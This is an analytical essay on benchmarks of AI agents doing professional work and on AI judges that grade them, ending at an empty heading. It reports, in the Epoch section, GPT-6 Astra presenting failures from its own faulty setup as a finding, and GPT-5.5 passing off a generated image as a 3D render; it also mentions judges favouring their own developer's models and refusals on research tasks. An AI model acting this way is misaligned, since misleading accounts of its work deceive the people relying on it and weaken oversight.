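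Hedging is sometimes right, as Bennett and colleagues admit. If the files don't settle a question, a careful analyst would mention both possibilities. The penalty for hedging is fair only because the new version contains the information needed to choose. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the project's communications for it in only about 15% of runs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 93.1%. When Kimi K3 did search, its results improved more than those of any other model, so its low score on these tasks partly reflects how rarely it searched rather than a lack of skill.

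Claude Fable 5.1 led the September ranking with 68.6%. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 84.2%, plus or minus 4.3 points. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* still lists Fable 5.1 at 68.6% beside newer models, which suggests that the September and November scores are based on the same tasks and measure. January's 24.0% is not directly comparable with these scores, because Mercor had since halved the number of tasks and clarified the rest. Mercor says the clearer tasks raised scores overall.

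Mercor published the original tasks, rubrics and model answers, so anyone can repeat the test, but publishing the answers also raises the risk that they end up in models' training data. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of how agents use tools, repeated the test with its own scaffold and left each model at its default reasoning effort. Mercor uses the maximum, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

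### TheAgentCompany: colleagues who can answer questions

An agent in one of Mercor's worlds can read old emails but can't write to anyone and get a reply. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), an earlier test built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon, allows this. It simulates a small software firm, with 175 tasks written by computer science students, software engineers and project managers. The agent has access to the firm's internal websites, which *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a later benchmark built on the same firm, describes as programs for managing projects, storing code, sharing files and chatting. Language models play the other employees. If the agent needs to know which candidate a manager prefers, it has to message the manager and use the reply.

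A grading program awards points at *checkpoints*, which are intermediate results such as having contacted the right person or saved a correct file. The score for a task is

½ × (points earned / points available) + ½ × *F*

where *F* is 1 if the agent earned every point and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an agent has to ask two colleagues what equipment they need, enter the requests in a spreadsheet and tell the finance manager the total. It earns one point for contacting each colleague, two for a correct spreadsheet and one for messaging the manager. If it does everything except message the manager, it earns four of the five points and scores ½ × 0.8 + 0 = 0.4. If it also sends the message, it scores ½ + ½ = 1, so that last step adds 0.6 to the score.

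The formula gives credit for progress but keeps the score for every unfinished task below one half. This cap is sensible because without it an agent could earn a respectable average by starting many tasks and finishing few. However, the formula still gives credit for work that may be of no use to anyone. In the example, the finance manager has learned nothing, whether the agent scored 0.4 or zero. The share of tasks fully completed is therefore easier to interpret than the average score.

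The best agent completed 24% of the tasks when the benchmark first appeared in December 2024. In a revised version from 2025, Xu and colleagues report 30%. Both figures are now only of historical interest because the agents they describe are several generations old.

The simulated colleagues test whether an agent notices that it lacks information and asks the right person, which most of these benchmarks leave out. But they are easier to deal with than real ones, because a language model playing a manager is always available, answers at once and will answer the same question repeatedly. Its replies can also vary between runs, so two agents may not get equally helpful answers.

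### Agents' Last Exam: results a program can check

Checkpoints are easy to program when the whole firm is simulated in software, but it is much harder to write a program that tests whether an animation or building design is good. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led from Berkeley, therefore accepts only tasks whose results can be checked, ideally by a program.

More than 250 professionals contributed, and many uploaded projects that had taken them days or weeks. Reviewers screened each proposal, engineers turned the accepted ones into runnable tests, and a committee of experts checked the reference results and the marking. The June 2026 version has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, covering the parts of the official US classification of occupations where the core work is digital. Some tasks are the same job with different inputs. Only 150 (about 10%) are public, and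 another 323 were still waiting for a final check.

The agent receives a description of the task and a virtual machine that contains the input files and has the professional software installed. It has up to five hours and must save its results in a particular folder. The reference results are also on the machine's file system but are hidden from the agent.

The most common marking scheme has two stages. If the task is to produce cutting instructions for a milling machine, for example, the program first checks whether the cutting tool would collide with anything. If it would, the score is zero. If not, the program measures how closely the finished surface would match the reference. A task counts towards the *pass rate* only if the agent gets full marks, while the *mean score* includes partial credit.

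This requirement affects which tasks the benchmark includes. Sun and colleagues would reject, for example, "design a role-playing game with monsters", because nobody could check the result objectively. They would accept a task to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. A client who commissions a game seldom wants an exact copy of another one. The benchmark covers many fields, but within each it favours work with a right answer over work that calls for taste or invention.

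In the first results, the best overall pass rate was 24.0%, for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The paper's abstract gives an average pass rate of 2.6% on the 38 hardest tasks, but the detailed results show that 2.6%, or one task out of 38, was the best result. Of the 15 combinations of model and mainstream scaffold listed there, four passed one task and eleven, including GPT-5.5 in Codex, passed none, for an average of about 0.7%.

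Newer scores appear on leaderboards run by Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the benchmark. All rows in this table refer to public tasks.

| Agent | Earlier version, 147 tasks: pass rate | Version 1.1, 122 tasks, November 2026: pass rate | Version 1.1: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Not listed among the top three | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 43.4% | 71.6% |
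| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 42.6% | 73.1% |

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* is the archived leaderboard, and its *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* is the current one. The same two models, in the same scaffolds, scored five and eight points higher on the current board. Unless the agents ran with different settings, the gain comes from the change of tasks. The 1,340 tasks that Berkeley withheld do little to protect either board's scores, because both boards list results on public tasks.

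An agent's mean score can be much higher than its pass rate, so comparing one with the other is misleading. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, gives its result on Agents' Last Exam as 59.3% without stating the measure. On the archived leaderboard, 59.3% is the model's mean score, and its pass rate is 34.2%. A reader who compared 59.3% with the 24.0% pass rate from June would conclude that agents had more than doubled their success rate in a few months. The pass rate rose by about ten points, and the tasks were slightly different.

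### Which work to sample

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.3% on GDPval's public tasks, 73.5% on APEX-Agents, 43.4% on the current version of Agents' Last Exam and 12% on GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis launched in November 2026. The scores differ partly because of how the work is marked, since a model can meet most of a rubric and still fail a test that requires full marks. The evaluators also disagree about which work is worth testing.

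*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) matched 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to the 1,016 occupations in the US labour market and found that developers concentrate on programming, while most employment and pay are in other fields. GDPval tries to correct this by choosing the sectors and occupations with the most money in them, and Agents' Last Exam by covering every digital field.

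Neither OpenAI's GDPval nor Agents' Last Exam gives a score that represents the economy. OpenAI used GDP and wages to choose the occupations but then gave each one the same number of tasks, so a small occupation counts as much as one that employs millions. A win rate of 47.6% therefore doesn't mean that the model matched professionals on 47.6% of paid work, even within these 44 occupations. Weighting each result by the occupation's wages would give a closer estimate of that share. Agents' Last Exam is also unrepresentative because some fields contributed far more tasks than others. Of the 122 public tasks in version 1.1, 19 are in health and medicine and two are in law.

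Sun and colleagues calculate that GDPval covers only 16 of their 55 fields and the Remote Labor Index only 14. This is a fair sign that both benchmarks leave out a lot, particularly in science and engineering. But the 55 fields are the team's own, the team used a language model for the matching, and any benchmark will look complete when measured against the categories it was built from.

SemiAnalysis rejects the whole approach. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that AI's effects are spread very unevenly across the economy and will become more uneven. They say many ordinary tasks already don't justify the price of the strongest models, so a test meant to track those models should focus on work that someone would pay to have them do. GDPx leaves out fields such as government and real estate. Its 206 tasks, made with 14 specialist data suppliers,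 cover eleven areas, including chip design, biology, law, quantitative trading, software engineering and AI research.

The best argument for GDPx is that its scores still separate strong models. Opus 5.5 led with 12% at launch on 1 November, and by 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%. On GDPval's public tasks, Mercor's top five models all scored between 86% and 89%, which leaves little room to rank them.

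GDPx is a much weaker guide to AI's economic effects. Kan and colleagues choose the fields in which they expect AI to matter most, so the results can't show whether they are right. Their point about price also depends on today's prices. A task that doesn't justify an expensive model this year may justify a cheaper model of equal ability next year. A benchmark without ordinary office work would miss this, even though far more people do that work than design chips.

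Developers restrict what their models will do in cybersecurity and biology, and some models refuse or get blocked on tasks in those fields and in alignment research. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking that leaves out all three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. They think either ranking could be called the correct one. The full ranking is more useful to a company buying a model for biology, since a refusal is as useless to it as a wrong answer, while the second is better for learning what a model is able to do.

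*JobBench* (2026) has 130 tasks from 35 occupations, chosen for what workers said they would like to hand over to an AI system rather than for the value of the work. The agent gets a folder of mixed reference files, and graders use 4,631 yes-or-no criteria, about 36 per task. The criteria form chains, and the agent gets credit for a chain only if every step in it is right. In May 2026 the best of 36 models, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, scored 45.9 out of 100.

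JobBench is meant to steer developers as well as measure their models. Developers tend to improve their models at whatever popular benchmarks test, so a benchmark of unwanted chores might lead to agents that help people rather than replace them. This could work, but choosing tasks this way makes JobBench a poor basis for forecasting employment. Employers usually decide what to automate, and they may care little about which tasks their staff dislike. An agent that took over everything in JobBench could leave workers with better jobs or no jobs, depending on how much of their time those tasks took up.

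No single sample settles the dispute, because the right one depends on the question. GDPval's method suits someone who wants to know how much paid office work AI might affect, provided the results are weighted by wages. GDPx suits someone comparing the newest models for demanding technical work, and JobBench suits a developer deciding what to build for workers. It is a mistake to quote a score from one benchmark to answer a question that suits another.

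### What the evaluators gain and lose by writing the tasks

Invented documents let evaluators test agents on work whose real files they could not use. Personal information in the files kept most legal work out of the Remote Labor Index, whereas Mercor could include 160 legal tasks because its experts made up the clients. Of Mercor's 33 worlds, 22 involve only fictional organisations. Evaluators can also write several versions of a task. Agents' Last Exam has 18 different workpieces for one machining task, all marked by the same program, so an agent that has memorised one answer gains little on the others.

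A folder made up for a test is only as confusing as its designers thought to make it. A real folder might contain a second version of the budget that nobody remembers the reason for. Nobody buys the work in these tests either, so its value is an estimate. OpenAI calculated its average of $391 per GDPval task by multiplying the estimated hours by a typical hourly wage.

Complete briefs make the work easier, as they do in the Remote Labor Index. Patwardhan and colleagues tested this effect by cutting GDPval requests to 42% of their original length, removing hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the context. The revised APEX-Agents tests something similar, because the agent now has to look for some of its instructions in old emails. But unlike an employee, the agent knows that there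 is exactly one answer to find there.

TheAgentCompany is the only one of the four built around colleagues who reply. In the other three, as in the Remote Labor Index, the agent hands in its work once and has no contact with the person who wants it. Such tasks leave out much of what professionals do. Before writing the tasks in APEX-Agents, Mercor asked 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers how they spend their working time. The core activities on which it based the tasks took up 47% of it, and the rest went on meetings, messages, administration, learning and unproductive time. Passing every task in APEX-Agents would therefore show only that an agent can do work like those core activities.

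Finally, some authors choose tasks because current models fail them. Mercor's experts could test their drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and rewrite them until they were hard enough. Those three models then scored between 18.3% and 18.4%, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which had not been used to test drafts, scored higher. This may be a coincidence, since GPT-5.2 is also newer than GPT-5, but it would be expected if the experts had written tasks around the three models' weaknesses. The hardest group in Agents' Last Exam was more clearly chosen this way, because it consists of tasks that most agents failed completely.

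Selecting hard tasks is a reasonable way to leave room for future models to improve, but it makes agents' first scores lower than they would be on ordinary work. It can also make later progress look faster, because a new model only has to avoid the particular mistakes the authors were looking for. Mazeika and colleagues also avoided work that AI could already do, but they excluded whole categories rather than rewriting individual projects until an agent failed. A first score of 2.5% on real commissions is therefore better evidence of how agents handled that kind of work at the time than a first score of 24% on tasks that experts had adjusted to be difficult.

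## Tests on an evaluator's own work and records of hired work

An evaluator can take realistic office tasks from its own work instead of simulating an office. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test of how well agents do its own staff's jobs. The best agents met 65% of the requirements, yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work. Records from freelance marketplaces provide evidence without a test, by showing what clients still pay people to do when they could try an AI system instead.

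### Epoch's test

Anson Ho tried the idea on a small scale in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026). The method was to pick tasks people regularly do at work, see how well AI does them, and repeat the test as models improve. The agents failed all of Ho's tasks, though Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) expanded this into the Epoch Automation Reports. According to Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

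Epoch marked the work against rubrics based on what it expects of its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to the agent. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with well-defined tasks.

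### Why 65% of the requirements is not enough

Suppose a report has to meet ten requirements, and an agent has the same independent chance of meeting each one. If that chance is 65%, the agent would meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 90% it would meet them all 35% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. Most of the gain in finished work would therefore come from the last few percentage points.

An agent that misunderstands a task tends to miss several requirements at once, so the requirements aren't independent. In the first APEX-Agents results, Gemini 3 Flash met about 40% of the requirements in an average task. If each task had four independent requirements, it would have passed fewer than 3% of tasks, but it passed 24%. Calculating a pass rate from an average rubric score therefore requires knowing how the missed requirements are distributed across tasks.

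The requirements also differ in difficulty. Hong and colleagues warn that agents may be meeting the easy ones, so 65% need not mean that they are 65% of the way to automating the work. In research design, for example, the agents could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

GPT-6 Astra had to test other models in a pilot experiment. It set their token limit too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, when they came from its own careless setup, a case of weak elicitation. The work was otherwise complete, so a requirement to run a pilot and report a finding would have counted as met even though the finding was wrong. A colleague who read only the conclusions could easily have believed them, because the error was visible only in the individual runs.

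Fable 5.1's mistake was easier to see. It had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from, but it crammed so much information into its chart that readers would have struggled to find the point. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. Adding information often helps satisfy a list of requirements, but part of the designer's skill here was leaving things out.

Work like this can still save time if someone is willing to repair it. But they have to find the mistakes first, as with the unsuccessful work in GDPval, and someone who has to check every run of an experiment may save very little time.

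Agents reached Epoch's standard on one task, making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, so Epoch removed the task from the test and now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing it makes sense if the aim is to find what agents still can't do, but it also means that agents fail the remaining tasks partly because of how Epoch selected them. If the chart had stayed as a twelfth task with full marks, a 65% average would have become about 68%. More importantly, the result would have been one task automated out of twelve instead of none out of eleven.

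In November 2026, Epoch tested six newer models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for employees. This is compatible with Fable 5.2's reported 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, since a model can complete two in five freelance projects and still be too unreliable to take over the work of a particular office.

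### How far the result extends

The test's main strength is that Epoch knows what the work is for. A hired grader can check whether a chart matches the brief, but Epoch's staff also know whether they would publish it. They know which conventions they would expect a new employee to learn without being told, and they would have to deal with the consequences of a bad experiment. The agents also had to find what they needed in a real organisation's material, which nobody had sorted into a folder for each task.

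Eleven tasks is a small sample, though. If an agent's scores have a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the standard error of its average is about 7.5 points. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra could then differ in ability despite their tie, and a five-point gap between two models would be weak evidence that one is better. Running each task only once adds noise, because the same agent might have set a sensible token limit on a second try.

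All the tasks also come from one employer, Epoch, whose staff study AI. Agents might do much better at an insurance office, which has more routine paperwork and probably fewer experiments to design, or they might do worse if the work there depends on old software or phone calls. Epoch's taste in charts is a smaller problem than it may seem, because other employers also have house styles that a new designer has to learn.

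Epoch's staff have a personal stake in judging whether software could replace them, which could make them strict about faults they would forgive in a colleague. But they would also benefit from handing over tedious work, and Epoch's reputation depends on measuring AI accurately. The retired chart task is some reassurance, because Epoch accepted that an agent was good enough and changed its own workflow. Hiding who made each deliverable, as GDPval tries to do, protects against bias more generally.

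### What clients pay freelancers to do

Hiring records avoid some of these problems because they cover millions of jobs, and the clients were spending their own money rather than filling in a rubric. But the records show what clients asked people to do, and an agent's success or failure is at most one of the reasons for those requests.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, appeared on 10 November 2026. It compares what people use ChatGPT for with what they hire freelancers for, and traces how demand changes as AI use grows. The researchers found that demand was shifting between services and that clients were combining skills in new ways. Clients also asked for AI in more kinds of work, and AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours.

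Both companies benefit from this conclusion. OpenAI sells models that might replace freelancers, so evidence that AI creates larger projects for them is good publicity. Upwork makes money when clients hire through its marketplace, and it also sells AI services. In the announcement of its yearly workforce study, Upwork (2026) calls itself a "human and AI-powered work marketplace". A finding that clients need people who can use AI suits that business well. These interests are a reason to compare the finding with other records, though they don't make it false.

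*扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. This is more convincing than the company's reassurances, such as the statement in its *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* that substitution is "limited and transitional". A company has little to gain from telling investors that its market is shrinking, although blaming AI may sound better than admitting to losing customers.

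Huxiu also reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while average earnings per contract fell by 13%. Together, these figures imply that total earnings in the category rose by about 65%. The fall in earnings per contract seems to conflict with the larger budgets in the OpenAI study. Both can be true if AI-related projects are larger than other projects but have been getting cheaper, or if the two analyses count different jobs as AI-related.

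Average budgets can also rise without any project growing. Suppose clients post ten jobs at $100 and ten at $1,000, for an average of $550. If they start doing nine of the small jobs themselves with ChatGPT, the average rises to $918, although freelancers have less work and none of the remaining jobs pays more.

### Upwork's test of agents with experts

Upwork also published a test of its own, the Human+Agent Productivity Index, in November 2025. *Can AI Agents Replace Freelancers?* (Yanakiev, 2026) describes the test's more than 300 client projects, which Upwork chose because they were simple and well defined. Pairing an agent with a human expert raised completion rates by up to 70% over agents working alone.

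That figure is hard to interpret without the starting point. A 70% increase could take an agent from 10% to 17% or from 50% to 85%, and "up to" means that other results were lower. The comparison also leaves out hiring the expert without the agent, which clients can already do. If the expert alone would have finished nearly all of these simple projects, the result shows only that experts can improve agents' results. To show that agents help experts, Upwork would need to compare the time and cost of hiring an expert with and without an agent.

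The result supports what Upwork sells, which is people and AI working together. Yanakiev, who has a similar interest as co-founder of a platform for freelancers, advises readers to take Upwork's interest into account. The models are also about a year old, and an expert may add less to a stronger agent's work or take longer to find its subtler mistakes.

Projects as simple as those in the test account for less than 6% of what clients spend on services through Upwork. This suggests that in 2025 agents had a good chance of working alone on only a small part of the market. Simple projects probably make up a larger share of jobs than of spending, because they tend to be cheap.

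### Why demand cannot confirm a success rate

In both the hiring records and the benchmarks, AI affects simple, well-defined work first. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (June 2025) reported from Upwork's data that AI was already replacing simple, repetitive work. Epoch's agents likewise did best on well-defined tasks. In the count of Upwork postings that Huxiu cites, translation fell by 20% and writing by 32%. The Remote Labor Index mostly excludes writing as too easy for AI.

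However, demand for some freelance work has fallen by more than the share of projects that agents can complete. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* covers research on 1.4 million job listings from July 2021 to July 2023. After ChatGPT's launch, demand for jobs that were easy to automate fell by 21% relative to manual-intensive jobs. More than two years after those data end, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index still completed only 2.5% of projects. The gap makes sense partly because the two samples cover different work, and partly because a client doesn't need an agent that can finish a project alone. Someone who used to pay for product descriptions can draft them with a chatbot, correct the mistakes and accept a slightly worse result than a professional's.

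A simple model shows why the success rate can't be recovered from the number of postings. Let *a* be the share of clients who try AI before hiring, *s* the share of those who are satisfied with the result, and *g* the growth in demand for other reasons. The number of postings, relative to before, is then

(1 + *g*) × (1 − *a* × *s*)

If postings fall by 20% and *g* is zero, *a* × *s* must be 20%. That could mean every client tried AI and 20% were satisfied, or a quarter tried it and 80% were satisfied. If underlying demand had meanwhile grown by 20%, *a* × *s* would be 33%. Because *s* includes clients who fixed the work themselves and clients with low standards, even a correct value would not be an automation rate.

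*g* is also unlikely to be zero. Postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories in Huxiu's figures, which could reflect a weak economy or clients moving to other platforms as well as AI. Better AI can also lead to more hiring, for example when a client uses it to build a rough prototype of an app and then hires a developer to finish it.

Prices are also hard to interpret. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes UCLA research that followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. In the job categories most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7%. Profiles, education, job history and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the posted hourly rate became more useful. Clients may have decided that a cheaper freelancer with AI tools could do the job as well as an experienced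 one. That would be an important effect of AI, but it could happen even if agents failed every project they attempted alone.

A marketplace could get closer to a success rate by recording each job a client gave to an agent, how much of the work a person had to correct, and whether the client accepted the result. Even this record would cover only the jobs that clients thought an agent could do.

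## Whether an AI judge can replace a human one

Grading the Remote Labor Index and GDPval takes people so much time that evaluators have tried AI judges on both. How well the judges work depends partly on the kind of verdict they have to give.

### Three kinds of verdict

Marking against a rubric is easiest when each requirement is a plain fact, such as the £7,947 total in the school's lighting quote. Brand and Burnham consider an AI judge reasonable for APEX-Agents because its rubrics consist of such self-contained facts.

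Other requirements are harder for an AI judge to check. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long business projects. Its rubric judge sees the agent's submission but not the cited source files. Under its instructions, the judge must check that citations are present, specific and well formed, but must not fail an item because it can't open the source. An agent that invented a plausible page reference could therefore pass.

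In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge gets two deliverables for the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. This is easier than judging each deliverable against a fixed standard. But one can win even when both are unusable, so the results rank the agents without showing whether anyone could use their work.

An acceptance decision, as in the Remote Labor Index, requires a standard. The judge has to decide for itself which files to open and which faults matter, and then whether a reasonable client would accept the work. Nobody has written down exactly how good the work must be to meet that standard.

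### The Center for AI Safety's trial

In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety reported a test of an AI judge on acceptance decisions. The judge was itself an agent, built on one of the strongest models available. It opened the evaluated agent's deliverable and the professional's in real applications, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether the client would accept the evaluated agent's work.

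The Center first set the judge's strictness using work from four earlier agents: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. People had passed 3.3% of these agents' deliverables overall, so the Center adjusted a single threshold for all projects until the judge passed about 3%. It then ran the judge at that threshold on two newer models whose work it had not used for tuning.

| Agent | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge | Overestimate |
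|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents | 3.3% | about 3% | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

Other reasonable thresholds gave similar overestimates, of roughly 3 times for GPT-5.5 and 2.5 times for Opus 4.8.

If the judge graded all 240 projects, it passed 43 of GPT-5.5's, while people passed 15, so at least 28 of the judge's passes were wrong. For Opus 4.8, at least 25 of its 45 passes were wrong. A buyer who relied on this judge would have accepted more bad work than good.

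### Why the order can be right when the level is wrong

The judge still ranked the models much as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 (1 means the order is identical). This measure is coarse with so few models, since swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five lowers it from 1 to 0.90. The judge scored both new models well above the old ones, but only 0.9 points apart, whereas people scored them 2.1 points apart.

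A short formula shows how the order can survive such a large error. Let *h* be the share of deliverables that people accept, *t* the share of those that the judge also passes, and *f* the share of rejected deliverables that the judge wrongly passes. The judge's pass rate is then

*h* × *t* + (1 − *h*) × *f*

For the four earlier agents, *f*, the judge's chance of passing a bad deliverable, was at most about 3.4%, even if every pass was wrong. It was at least 12.4% for GPT-5.5 and 11.4% for Opus 4.8, even if the judge passed all the good work. The judge was therefore at least three times as likely to pass a bad deliverable from either newer agent as from an earlier one.

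This probably happened because the bad deliverables had changed. A threshold that excludes the obvious failures of 2025 can still accept a floor plan with subtler faults. A better model succeeds more often and its failures are more convincing, and both raise the score the judge gives it. The ranking of models therefore usually stays correct, but it could become wrong if a model learned to fail convincingly without succeeding more often.

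The critic agent that reviewed the newer models' work may have made this worse, because the faults left after its checks were more likely to be ones an AI reviewer misses. If the earlier agents had no critic, as seems likely, some of the overestimate comes from the new set-up rather than the new models.

Tuning the threshold couldn't reveal any of this, because it only matched the total number of passes. A judge that passed 3.3% of the old deliverables at random would have met the target equally well. Evaluators can't correct the judge's scores by dividing them by a constant either, because the overestimate differed between the two new models, and measuring it for the next one would require human grades. The Center concludes that the judge is useful for tracking relative progress but can't replace people for measuring absolute ability. That seems right when the differences between models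 are large, but when they are small, even the ranking is doubtful.

### The bathroom that was only a picture

The Center argues that the judge fails because grading requires the same skills that agents lack. Its example is GPT-5.5's bathroom picture from the apartment project. The client wanted a render, a picture that a program calculates from a 3D model, so it shows the room as designed. GPT-5.5 instead made an attractive picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

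A judge that opened only the picture would see a finished bathroom. To detect the fake, it would have to open the 3D project in suitable software and notice that the picture couldn't have come from the shapes in it. The Center says a judge that can't reliably operate the software won't do this, though it doesn't report what its own judge decided about this deliverable. The client would eventually find out, perhaps when they asked for the same room from another angle.

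Telling the judge to open every 3D file would help against this trick. Inspecting a 3D model takes less skill than building one, so agents may become competent judges of such work before they are competent designers. But the judge would have to keep up with agents that are also getting better at producing convincing fakes.

### GDPval's automated grader

OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval makes pairwise comparisons. It is based on GPT-5, and OpenAI trained it to choose between an agent's deliverable and a professional's as an expert would. To test it, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value: 1 if the grader preferred the agent's work, 0 if it preferred the professional's, and ½ for a tie. The agreement between an expert's verdict *H* and the automated grader's verdict *A* is the average of

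1 − |*H* − *A*|

Agreement between two graders counts as 0 if they make opposite choices and ½ if only one of them calls a tie. By this measure, the automated grader's agreement with experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between experts.

The gap of about five points is larger than it looks because random verdicts would also agree often. Two graders who picked winners by coin toss would score 50%, and two who chose randomly among win, loss and tie would score about 56%. Counting only agreement above chance, the automated grader fell short of the experts by between a quarter and a third.

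Agreement is also weak evidence that the overall score is right. Suppose an AI judge and an expert pick opposite winners in 20 comparisons out of 100. The agent's win rate stays the same if the judge favours the agent in ten of those 20 and the professional in the other ten, but rises by 20 points if the judge favours the agent in all 20. The Center cites GDPval's five-point gap in agreement to support its own finding of a threefold overestimate. Both results count against replacing people, but the two figures can't be compared because they measure different things.

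The automated grader doesn't attempt 12 of the 220 public tasks. It has no internet access and can run only Python, which rules out three software tasks, and it has trouble with sounds other than speech. Missing fonts can also change how it renders a document. Excluding tasks the grader can't inspect is better than recording a guess, but the automated results then cover a slightly different set of tasks.

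### GDPval-AA

Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, in which AI judges compare models' work on the 220 public tasks. In February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge, and the comparison included no human work. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a panel of judges and an Elo scale, on which ratings are calculated from wins and losses. It set human performance at 1000 on this scale, and Claude Fable 5 scored 1818.

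A 400-point lead on the usual Elo scale means odds of 10 to 1. Taken literally, Fable 5's 818-point lead would mean that the judges preferred its work to a professional's about 99 times out of 100. The highest human-graded score that Brand and Burnham list from February is 74%, including ties, for GPT-5.2 Pro. Fable 5 is a newer model, but 99% is hard to believe for tasks on which experts agree only 71% of the time. The judges may overrate AI work, or the scale may exaggerate large differences. Either way, the June ratings are poor evidence of how far models had passed professionals.

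The current version, 2.1, fixes the scale by giving the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1600. Ratings from June and November are therefore not directly comparable. For each comparison, Artificial Analysis draws one of three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5, except that Gemini 3.8 Flash judges every task with audio or video. The judge gets the task, the reference files and the two submissions, randomly labelled A and B. Software first converts documents, slides and spreadsheets into text and images, so the judge doesn't use the files as a client would.

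On 26 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error were 25 to 27 points, so the judges' scores didn't clearly separate the top three. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest reported score on the Remote Labor Index, was sixth with 1830. The two benchmarks test very different work, so this doesn't show that the judges are wrong.

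### Preferences for family, length and polish

An AI judge may favour work by models from its own developer. OpenAI's automated grader agreed less with experts when it assessed capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. Capable models are harder to grade because their work is closer to a professional's. But on models from other developers, including Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest in the test, the grader agreed with experts nearly as often as experts agreed with each other. Lower agreement is only indirect evidence of favouritism, since it doesn't show which way the grader erred.

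Artificial Analysis looked for the same preference in Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work made with the legal AI company Harvey, and found minimal bias. The judges in that test, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, each mark every rubric item. The items are narrow yes-or-no questions that leave little room for taste, so the result may not carry over to GDPval-AA, where a judge chooses between whole deliverables.

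Using several judges reduces the effect of any one judge favouring its own developer's models. Suppose a Claude judge picks a Claude model over an equally good rival 60% of the time. The model would gain about 70 Elo points if that judge decided every comparison, but only about 23, roughly the published margin of error, if it decided a third of them and the other judges were neutral. Anthropic has nine of the top 15 entries on GDPval-AA and OpenAI has none, although both have a model on the panel, so favouritism is unlikely to be the main reason for the order. But a panel can't correct a preference that all its judges share, such as a liking for long reports.

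A longer answer can score higher even with a fair judge, because it has more chances to satisfy a rubric. The agents that gave several answers to APEX-Agents tasks passed them this way. Artificial Analysis adjusts for length on HealthBench, a test of replies to health questions, but describes no such adjustment for GDPval-AA.

Harvey LAB-AA penalises answers that add invented facts. In Harvey's studies, such inventions often determined which of two otherwise comprehensive answers experts preferred. The rubrics have a median of 55 items per task, but a list of things to include can't cover everything an agent might make up. One AI judge therefore lists suspected false statements, and another tries to dismiss each one. If even one serious invention remains, the task scores zero.

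AA-Briefcase evaluates presentation separately from substance. According to Artificial Analysis, a rubric covers instructions, evidence and conclusions, one pairwise comparison covers the quality of the analysis, and another covers presentation. Readers can then see whether a model is ahead because of its analysis or its presentation. The separation may be incomplete, because a judge comparing the analysis still sees the layout.

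### What human graders get wrong

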